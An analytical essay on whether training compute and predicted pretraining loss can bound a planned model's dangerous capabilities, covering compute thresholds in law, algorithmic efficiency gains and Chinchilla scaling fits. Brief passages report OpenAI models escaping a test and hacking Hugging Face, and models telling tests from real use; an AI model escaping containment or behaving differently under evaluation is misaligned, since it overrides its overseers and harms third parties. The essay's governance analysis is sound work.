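# Can bounding calculations rule out dangerous capabilities before a model is trained?

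## What a bound must show before training begins

A bounding calculation is meant to show that a quantity cannot exceed a stated value, whatever the unknown details turn out to be. In AI safety, the quantity is what a planned model will be able to do. Before training, a developer knows the model's size, the amount of training data and the amount of computing the training will take. The hope is to show from facts like these that the model cannot acquire a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could contribute to severe harm. Examples include giving substantial help with biological weapons and hacking autonomously.

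Abilities come in degrees, so ruling out a dangerous capability requires specifying the level a model must stay below. Developers already set such levels, which they call capability thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes them as levels of ability, fixed in advance, that call for additional safety measures. A successful bound would show, before training starts, that the model will stay below its capability threshold.

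### How a model gets its abilities

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages, and a model can gain new abilities in most of them.

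After collecting and filtering the data, developers pretrain the model to predict a very large body of text or other material. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it gives the model broad knowledge without fitting it to any particular job. Post-training then changes the weights further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on chosen examples of the work it should do. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts, and the training process rewards the good ones. A computer can often check the attempts in mathematics and programming.

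A model's abilities can still grow after its weights are fixed. Developers use software known as scaffolding to connect the model to a web browser, a memory and a computer it can operate. They also let it use more inference compute, the computation that goes into running a trained model, on long chains of intermediate reasoning before it answers. Elicitation is the effort to draw out the most a trained model can do, whether by prompting, tools, extra thinking time or more fine-tuning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute, whereas earlier ones came mostly from larger models and more pretraining. This shift makes abilities harder to bound in advance, because pretraining is the stage developers know most about beforehand.

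### Why not wait and test the model?

Tests can only be run once a model exists, and their results need interpretation. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), safety arguments based on testing often assume that a model which does not show a capability in tests probably cannot do harm with it, and that testers will see weaker precursors before the dangerous ability arrives. Neither assumption is certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go undetected. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, similarly complains that current safety tests "only tell us one side of the story".

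Companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before releasing them to the public. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) gives the example of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattack, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement. Rules that apply at release come too late to cover this internal use. A thief could also steal the weights during training. Koessler and colleagues therefore count the start of a large training run, along with release, among the high-stakes decisions a company makes. When a training run starts, the company has no test results for the new model and must rely on calculations and results from older models.

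### What is known beforehand

The best-known input is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that training requires. The unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as a multiplication or addition. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that before the run, developers can estimate training compute from the architecture and the amount of data. Developers have good reason to estimate it carefully, since a large run costs millions of dollars.

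For most language models the estimate fits on one line:

C ≈ 6ND

The rule C ≈ 6ND estimates training compute C, in FLOP, from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. It goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token.

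Two imaginary training runs serve as examples from here on. The small run trains a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens. The large run trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens.

- Small run: 6 × (1 × 10⁸) × (2 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP
- Large run: 6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The large run takes five million times as much computation as the small one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) calculate FLOP by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieve. The same formula can convert FLOP into machine time. The Commission's example assumes an Nvidia H100 chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. At that rate, one chip would finish the small run in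 about 40 minutes, and ten thousand would finish the large run in two weeks. The large run still falls a little short of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

The 6ND rule is rough. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compares it with a detailed count for three of Meta's Llama 2 models and finds the detailed count 12 to 20% higher. Part of the difference is the compute needed to relate each token to the others in the passage, which is a larger share of the total in small models. For example, a model with 12 layers and an internal width of 768 has about 85 million parameters by Kaplan and colleagues' count, which makes it close in size to the model in the small run. If it reads 4,096 tokens at a time, their fuller formula gives 44% more compute per token. Conversely, for designs that use only part of the model on each token, 6ND is too high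 unless N counts only the active parameters, as it does in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026).

Compute for reinforcement learning needs to be counted separately. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts 2N per token for generating the model's attempts, another 2N for scoring them with a reference copy of the same size, and the usual 6N for the update, or about 10N per generated token. The figures for the two example runs cover pretraining only.

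Modest errors in compute estimates are not very troubling. The European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, partly because some are made before training is complete. A safety argument that would fail if training used 30% more compute than estimated has too little margin to rely on anyway.

Before training, a developer has no measurements of the finished model. The most readily available measurement will be the pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of text held back from training. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. A loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of e², about 7.4, which means that the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely tokens. Developers can predict the loss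 of a planned run from smaller runs, using fitted formulas known as scaling laws.

### The two links in the argument

Training compute and pretraining loss matter here only as indicators of risk. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which training compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, and they stress that none of these correlations is perfect. Imperfect correlations are good enough for their purpose, which is choosing which models deserve a regulator's attention. Ruling out a dangerous capability before training requires a firm limit on how low the loss can go with the planned compute, and another on what a model with that loss can do.

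A bound must first show that the known inputs limit some measure of the model's performance. For example, it might show that no model trained with 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP can get its pretraining loss below some value (lower loss means better performance). It must then show that a model within that limit lacks the dangerous ability, for example that no model with a loss at or above that value can give substantial help with a biological weapon. The measure could also be a test score or the number of facts a model can store.

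People tend to focus on the link from inputs to a measurable quantity such as loss, because the mathematics deals with that link. The link from the quantity to an ability is usually weaker. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and an ability may depend on very little of that text. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives the example of elementary arithmetic. Only a small set of tokens involves arithmetic, but a model has to internalise the rules to predict those tokens, so a tiny difference in overall loss may accompany a large difference in what the model can do.

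Learning a dangerous skill can change a model's overall loss very little, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that one token in 100,000 concerns a certain kind of laboratory work. In a training run of 10 trillion tokens, that is still 100 million tokens. If the model goes from near ignorance of the subject, with a loss of 5 on those tokens, to real competence, with a loss of 1, its overall loss falls by 0.00004. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a similarly sized one with 48 layers, and they reasonably treated this as a slight difference. But at a loss of 2, 3% is 0.06, which is 1,500 times the change from learning the laboratory work.

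A different measurable quantity might do better, but the gap in understanding is general. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, says it is well established that the size and diversity of the data are broadly connected to overall performance, but uncertain how particular features of data and training produce new capabilities.

### How a bound differs from a forecast

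A bound is the claim that, for every training recipe r in an allowed set R and every elicitation method e in an allowed set E, the resulting system's ability stays below a threshold T. This includes recipes and methods that nobody has tried, and a single pair of r and e that reaches T refutes the bound. A forecast is only an estimate of what will probably happen. "The large run will most likely stay below the threshold" can still be a respectable forecast if the model exceeds the threshold, provided that this does not happen too often.

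Almost everything then depends on what R and E include. For the small run, if R contains every method that uses at most 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, it includes a run whose 2 billion tokens are all about virology, and a run that uses a learning algorithm someone will invent in 2028. If R contains only the developer's own training code on one fixed and filtered dataset, the claim is much easier to defend, but it doesn't cover the next run. Similarly, a developer who keeps the weights on its own servers might exclude heavy fine-tuning by outsiders from E. If somebody steals the weights, E has to include any elicitation the thief has the resources to carry out, and the original argument no longer applies.

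Scaling laws can support forecasts but not bounds, however well they fit. Heim and Koessler describe them as empirical observations about past models, with no guarantee that the relationship will persist. Current regulatory proposals mostly respect this distinction. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) assigns each AI system to the highest risk tier that any indicator suggests. It recommends that training compute "should set a floor, not a ceiling", because the correlation between compute and capability drifts as algorithms improve. Under that scheme, high training compute can move a system into a stricter tier, but low compute can't move it into a more lenient one. A bounding calculation would have to justify using low compute as grounds for a more lenient tier.

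### Which way the inequality has to run

The literature already contains different kinds of bounds on AI and compute, which are easy to confuse. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how much training compute would be enough for a model to match human experts at a task. A model's loss has two parts. One comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The other measures how far the model's output differs from human text, and it determines how soon a judge could tell the two apart. If this second part is 0.01 per token, an ideal judge who starts from even odds needs about 450 tokens to become 99% sure. Human judges need more. With enough compute, if the scaling laws continue to hold, the difference shrinks until an expert could read something as long as a scientific paper and still not know whether a person or the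 model wrote it. Barnett and Besiroglu argue that such a model must be at least as competent as the people it imitates.

Barnett and Besiroglu's result is, as they say, an upper bound on the compute required. Let C* be the least compute that produces the ability under any allowed recipe. Their argument shows that C* is at most some number U. Suppose U is 10³⁰ FLOP. The large run, at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is far below U, but we can't conclude anything about its safety from that, because C* could be 10³⁰ or it could be 10²². A model can be competent without imitating people perfectly. Barnett and Besiroglu mention that a program can be very good at Go while playing in a way that is easy to tell from a human's. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who reviewed the paper, asked for this point to be more prominent. He argued that indistinguishability is a sufficient condition but not a necessary one, so the paper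 gives "a conditional forecast of an upper bound" and does not predict when the ability will arrive (Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*).

To rule out an ability, one has to show that C*, the compute it requires, is at least some number L, and then keep the planned run below L. This lower bound is much harder to establish than an upper bound, which needs only one working recipe, because it has to hold for every possible recipe.

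The cost of training GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019, gives some idea of how far apart the two can be. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who puts the original training at 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU chips, for about $43,000. By January 2026, Karpathy could beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests with about three hours on eight H100s, for about $73. Cheaper and faster chips account for part of this roughly 600-fold fall in cost, so the ratio does not carry over to FLOP. But Karpathy also credits improvements to the training code, and nobody could have calculated from the 2019 run alone how much the code could be improved.

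## Limits from training compute

The simplest proposed bound uses training compute alone. It treats every model trained with fewer than X FLOP as too weak to be dangerous. This works only if X is no higher than C*, the least compute that can produce the dangerous capability under any allowed recipe. Several laws and proposals set a value for X, but no published reasoning derives one from an estimate of C*.

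### Where the numbers came from

The table compares the best-known compute thresholds with the large run, which would use 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The small run would use thousands of times less compute than any threshold listed.

| Rule | Line in FLOP | What happens above it | Large run as a multiple of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, evaluate and secure the model | 0.6 |
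| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government | 0.06 |
| The same order, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ | Reports to the government | 60, if it used such data |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports | 0.06 |
| MIRI's proposed agreement | 10²² | Monitoring | 600 |
| MIRI's proposed agreement | 10²⁴ | Prohibition | 6 |

In December 2023, European legislators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, just below the training compute of the best models of the day. The European Commission explained that this would capture GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider whose model is above the threshold can still argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing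 systemic risk.

President Biden's order of October 2023 set a general threshold of 10²⁶ operations, slightly above the training compute of any model then known, so it would first affect the next generation. The order did not explain how it chose that figure or the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, which was a thousand times lower. The lower threshold at least suits a field where models are much smaller and a narrow skill could be dangerous. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

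California adopted the compute threshold of 10²⁶, first in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and then in SB 53, which he signed a year later. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* combined compute with a cost threshold and would have let a state agency change the compute thresholds from 2027. SB 53 became less flexible as it went through the legislature. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments meant to address opponents' concerns excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to make adjustments by regulation.

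The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon, wants much lower caps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitoring those above 10²², and capping post-training at 10²³. These numbers make most sense alongside the agreement's hardware rule, which would require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s need about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and four years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore enter the monitored range but would struggle to reach the banned one. The agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training algorithms and allow the caps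 to be revised.

All these thresholds were based on the models or chips that existed at the time. That is a sensible way to decide whom a rule should cover, but it gives no reason to think that a model trained with 90% of the threshold compute is safe.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a way to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Compute is known early and is easy to calculate, and outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it without learning a developer's secrets. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so the burden of scrutiny falls on companies that can afford it. Other measures, including direct tests of capability, are better guides to risk, but a regulator can't use a test result to decide which models to test.

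On this view, crossing the compute threshold should trigger notification and evaluation, and the results should determine which safeguards the developer needs. Heim and Koessler would allow precautionary safeguards based on compute, provided that developers can drop them if they prove unnecessary. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay in the newsletter Transformer, describes the same arrangement as a two-stage system. It argues that evaluating every new model would ruin startups and waste effort on thousands of models that foreseeably pose no such risk. The essay concedes that universal testing might catch some dangerous models that a compute filter would miss. A filter can still be useful if it misses a few dangerous models, but a compute bound can't rule out danger if any dangerous model falls below it.

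Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued against the thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), mainly because the relation between compute and ability is uncertain and keeps changing. Better data, fine-tuning, tools and longer reasoning can all make a model more capable with little or no extra pretraining. Researchers also have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and governments had published no justification for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Hooker would prefer thresholds that move with the current range of models, combined with an index of several risk measures.

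One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, which Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later with only 8 billion. By the 6ND rule, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and Llama 3 8B about 7 × 10²³. The difference in compute was only fivefold, compared with 22-fold in size, because Meta trained its model on some 15 trillion tokens, against Falcon's 3.5 trillion. A fivefold improvement within about a year would still invalidate any bound with a threefold margin.

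Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant challenges but lacks nuance about what the thresholds are for and misdescribes the regulations that already use them. They seem right, since neither the EU nor the US treated a model below its threshold as proven safe. But their reply gives up the stronger claim that a compute threshold can rule out dangerous capabilities, so Hooker's objections to that claim still need an answer. Heim and Koessler write that some models with low compute could pose significant risks, and they estimate that improvements after pretraining can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute.

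### Why a fixed number decays

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Effective compute adjusts for this by converting a run into the amount of compute that would have produced the same result at some earlier date. If the compute needed for fixed performance halves every h months, then a run of C FLOP carried out t months after the reference date has an effective compute of

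C_eff = C × 2^(t/h)

Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated h in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results on standard text-prediction tests, from models published between 2012 and 2023, and fitted a scaling law with added terms for the year of publication. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

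Suppose a developer judges the large run safe today and somebody repeats it two years later with the methods of that time. Its effective compute, measured by today's methods, depends on the halving time:

- 14 months: 6 × 10²⁴ × 3.3 ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- 8 months: 6 × 10²⁴ × 8 = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- 5 months: 6 × 10²⁴ × 28 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The repeated run would still be below the European threshold, which is measured in actual operations. But it would match the performance of a run well above that threshold and, at the fastest rate, above California's. At the central rate, performance that once took 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁵ after about 27 months.

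The data behind the eight-month figure end in 2023, and some later estimates put progress at a faster rate. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed would halve every six months, which would bring the repeated run to 9.6 × 10²⁵.

The work of Ho and colleagues implies that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025) looked for the innovations responsible. When they removed the main ones from small models, they could explain less than a 10-fold gain, and they estimated from the literature that everything they had not tested added less than another factor of 10. They then compared the transformer, on which current language models are based, with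 the older LSTM, which reads text one token at a time, by training both at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. When they extrapolated this trend to the largest training runs, they could explain a total gain of about 6,900-fold, mostly from the switch to transformers.

These findings are encouraging for bounds on small runs. A gain of less than 100-fold in eleven years means that the compute needed halved no faster than about every 20 months. If the past is a guide, a compute limit set for runs of about that size should therefore go out of date fairly slowly. The findings are discouraging for large runs, because an invention that seems to save almost no compute in a small experiment could save a great deal at 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer therefore can't learn from small trials how much safety margin it needs. However, the figure of 6,900 depends on a long extrapolation,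 and nobody has trained an LSTM at frontier scale to check it.

All these rates are averages over past inventions, and they measure general performance. Next year's best idea could improve performance ten times as much as last year's, or it could help especially with a dangerous skill. Multiplying by eight therefore gives a reasonable forecast of the large run's equivalent in two years, but not a bound on it.

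Regulators also have reasons to raise a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler would raise it if models just above it turned out to pose little risk, or if cheaper computing brought many small companies within its scope. Transformer's essay suggests raising it after each generation of models that passes its tests. These changes keep the threshold focused on the newest models, but dangerous abilities that first appear in those models can later be reached with less compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that better efficiency at first helps the leading developers most, since they have the most compute to apply it to, and then lets others reach the same abilities. A threshold that rises with the leading models would miss later models that reach those abilities with less compute.

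### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders could only guess how outdated the legal compute thresholds had become. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who co-wrote the 2020 work on scaling laws, wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that some used considerably less, and that McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. McCandlish also expected that progress could speed up, even without much larger training runs, as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

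backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes post-training. McCandlish did not name the models. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who has published detailed estimates of training runs, pointed out that "most" allows for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10²⁶. Nesov guessed that several Opus models used less. If so, the disclosure is serious evidence against 10²⁶ as a safe level. Anthropic put stricter safeguards against biological weapons on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for them, and later Opus models are more capable.

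The low figures were not entirely new. Willison quotes a note by the business professor Ethan Mollick, whom Anthropic had told in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At that time the company expected its future models to be much bigger. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its total compute spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million for all of 2023. A threshold applied to each training run doesn't capture most of this growth, which can go into experiments, serving customers and inference compute.

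McCandlish concluded that a legal line at 10²⁶ can miss capable models, and said that Anthropic had recommended 10²⁵ since June. The lower line might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. McCandlish also blamed reliance on the compute line for a gap in California's AI safety law, SB 53. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. That threshold may not refer to compute, so the case is weaker evidence against the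 compute line than McCandlish's figures for Claude.

Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP would restore some margin, but if the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, that margin would last only a little over two years. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Jared Kaplan, 2026) discusses limits based on pretraining loss, which would automatically account for better algorithms.

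On LessWrong, backslashN worried about international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, because unmonitored clusters might soon be enough for dangerous work. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the methods discovered since are three times as efficient, a model of the same level would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, which is hard to hide. This reasoning holds if those figures are right, but both are guesses, and the compute required falls with each more efficient method.

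### Specialised models and distillation

The legal thresholds mostly concern models with broad abilities. A model that learns a single subject can become much more capable in that subject with the same compute. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute in California, learned from DNA sequences instead of human language. Its smaller version has 7 billion parameters and trained on about 2.4 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA. By the 6ND rule, that training took about 10²³ FLOP, which matches the biological threshold in the revoked US order and is a hundredth of the European threshold and a sixtieth of the large run.

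In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King and colleagues (2025) used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. They fine-tuned the models on related phages and built about 300 of the proposed genomes in the laboratory, 16 of which produced working viruses. The experiment shows that a model trained with far less compute than the general thresholds can help design viruses, so an argument based on the compute of chatbots does not carry over to biological models. It does not prove that 10²³ FLOP is enough to make a weapon, because experts did much of the work and Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data.

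Distillation is another way to get more capability from a small amount of training compute. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so the student's training doesn't have to rediscover the teacher's methods. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by R1, the teacher. The student solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. The same base model reached 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it with a long run of reinforcement learning.

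Even if every example ran to 10,000 tokens and the student went through them all twice, 6ND puts its extra training at about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain Qwen. Whether a compute limit covers such a model depends on which operations count toward its total. Heim and Koessler note that the preamble to the EU AI Act would include the generation of synthetic data. But a developer who collects answers from somebody else's model may not know how much compute the teacher used. A bound must specify whether the set of allowed recipes R includes using the outputs of stronger models. If it does, any lower limit on C* from before those models existed may be useless.

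### How much compute does an ability need?

X should be set by working out the least compute that could produce the ability. Barnett and Besiroglu's calculation, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, gives only an upper bound on that amount. Estimates based on biology also concern how much compute would be enough, because they are based on the brain and evolution, which have already produced intelligence.

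In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith compared several ways of converting the brain's activity into arithmetic. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, with a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) turned such figures into training budgets. Cotra's lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs in the time a person takes to become a competent adult, about a billion seconds, or 32 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the total is about 10²⁴ FLOP. The evolution anchor is the computation performed by all animal nervous systems since they first appeared, about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

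Neither anchor can show that less compute is safe, because the process of evolution was not optimized to save computation and a brain does many things besides learning chemistry. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP isn't certain to produce a human-level mind either. Google's PaLM used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 and fell far short of one, because nobody knows how to copy the way the brain learns.

The lifetime anchor can, however, rule out some choices of X. If human learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, then some method reaches expert ability with that much compute, and C* can't be higher when R contains every possible learning algorithm. The European and Californian thresholds are both above this figure. Carlsmith's range for it runs from 10²² to 10²⁶, so even MIRI's ban at 10²⁴ may be too high if R includes every algorithm. The argument holds even though evolution has shaped newborn brains, because whatever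 a child inherits through its genes fits into less than a gigabyte, and a design that somebody has already written down takes no training compute. Defending an X above the lifetime anchor therefore requires excluding some algorithms from R, which a developer can do for its own planned run much more easily than a legislator can for everyone.

### The largest run anyone could carry out

Physical resources limit C directly, whatever algorithm a developer uses. The limit from electricity is the easiest to calculate. An H100 draws about 1,400 watts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, and at half its peak speed it performs about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. A 5-gigawatt data centre uses about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules in nine months, which is enough for roughly 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

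Sevilla, Besiroglu, Cottier and colleagues did this in much more detail for Epoch AI in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024). They allowed for better chips and examined four constraints: power, chip manufacturing, data supply and latency. Latency limits training because the steps must run in sequence, and each takes a minimum time however many chips share the work. Power was the tightest constraint. They expected a single site to have 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and a network of sites to have 2 to 45. They concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. In *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025), David Owen of Epoch AI still projected runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP, on clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

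The figure of 2 × 10²⁹ concerns physical limits, but it is a forecast, and a government that built power stations faster than expected could exceed it. The physics of chips provides something closer to a bound. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculated the least energy that present-day chip technology needs to switch transistors and move signals. They estimated a maximum of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ very low-precision operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of current chips. At that efficiency, the 5-gigawatt site could perform about 5 × 10³² operations in nine months.

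Even this generous ceiling is more than eight orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor, so nobody will reach human-level ability this decade by re-running all of evolution. The ceiling doesn't rule out methods that need less compute. It also doesn't help assess the large run, which is 30,000 times smaller than the run that Sevilla and colleagues think feasible.

Ceilings are also poor guides to how much compute companies have actually used. A comment under the LessWrong post *my picture of the present in ai* estimated about 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos by assuming 300 megawatts of chips running for three months at 40% of their peak speed. The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only what a company with that hardware could do. McCandlish complains that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude models.

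Limits on hardware are more useful when they apply to a particular group. Someone with a single H100 can perform at most about 1.6 × 10²² operations in a year at half its peak speed, or 3.1 × 10²² at full speed, and better algorithms don't change this limit. A safety argument about thieves or small laboratories can use such a limit if the number of chips they have is certain. The argument still needs a value of C* to compare with the limit, and it has to allow for anything they can start from, such as a stolen or freely available model that someone else has already trained.

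## Limits from predicted pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is a more direct indicator of a model's abilities than training compute is, and developers can predict it from the model's size and the amount of data. A bounding argument needs a link between known inputs and measured performance, and such a prediction would provide one if it were a firm limit on how low the loss can go.

### The Chinchilla formula

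The standard formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text. The losses roughly followed

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the predicted loss per token, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The team fitted the five constants to its results.

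- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It represents the unpredictability of the text itself.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. With α = 0.34, a tenfold larger model divides it by 2.2.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited data. With β = 0.28, ten times as much data divides it by 1.9.

The formula takes its name from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that the team trained to test its conclusions. With the original constants, the formula gives the following loss for the large run:

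L = 1.69 + 406.4/(10¹¹)^0.34 + 410.7/(10¹³)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.074 + 0.094 ≈ 1.86

Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and colleagues checked the fit two years later in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024). They read the data points off a graph in the original paper and found that the published constants fitted them poorly. The published margins of error were also implausibly narrow and would have required more than 600,000 training runs. One of the original team replied that the fitting program had stopped too early.

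| | Original constants | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Predicted loss, small run | 3.49 | 3.44 |
| Predicted loss, large run | 1.86 | 1.93 |

For the large run, the two predictions differ by 0.07, or less than 4%, but the curve is so flat at this scale that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. If the original constants are right, a run with a ninth of the large run's compute would reach 1.93, and if the refit is right, reaching 1.86 would take about 250 times the large run's compute. (Both figures assume that model and data grow in proportion.) The 0.07 gap is also about 1,700 times the change in loss that the earlier invented example gave for learning a dangerous kind of laboratory work.

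Both sets of constants were fitted to the same experiments, which went up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. The large run has six times as many parameters as the largest of those models and 20 times as much data as the longest run. At that scale most of the predicted loss is E, and no experiment has reached a loss close enough to E to measure it directly. Under the refit, a loss of 1.75 is impossible at any scale, but under the original constants it would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, well within what Sevilla and colleagues expect to be feasible by 2030.

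### GPT-4's loss

Extrapolation over long distances can still work. OpenAI described a successful case in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company fitted a simpler law, L(C) = aC^b + c, to models that used the same methods as GPT-4 and at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results from it, OpenAI predicted the final loss on a body of its own code that was not in the training data. The prediction was very accurate. (The company also predicted scores on some programming problems, which is harder.)

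If Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute is right, the largest of the small models used no more than about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. A developer with good small-scale data can therefore expect to predict loss much better than one who uses constants from another company's paper. But the success depended on OpenAI controlling the training recipe for both the small models and GPT-4. The company had learned what would happen if it trained a much larger model in the same way.

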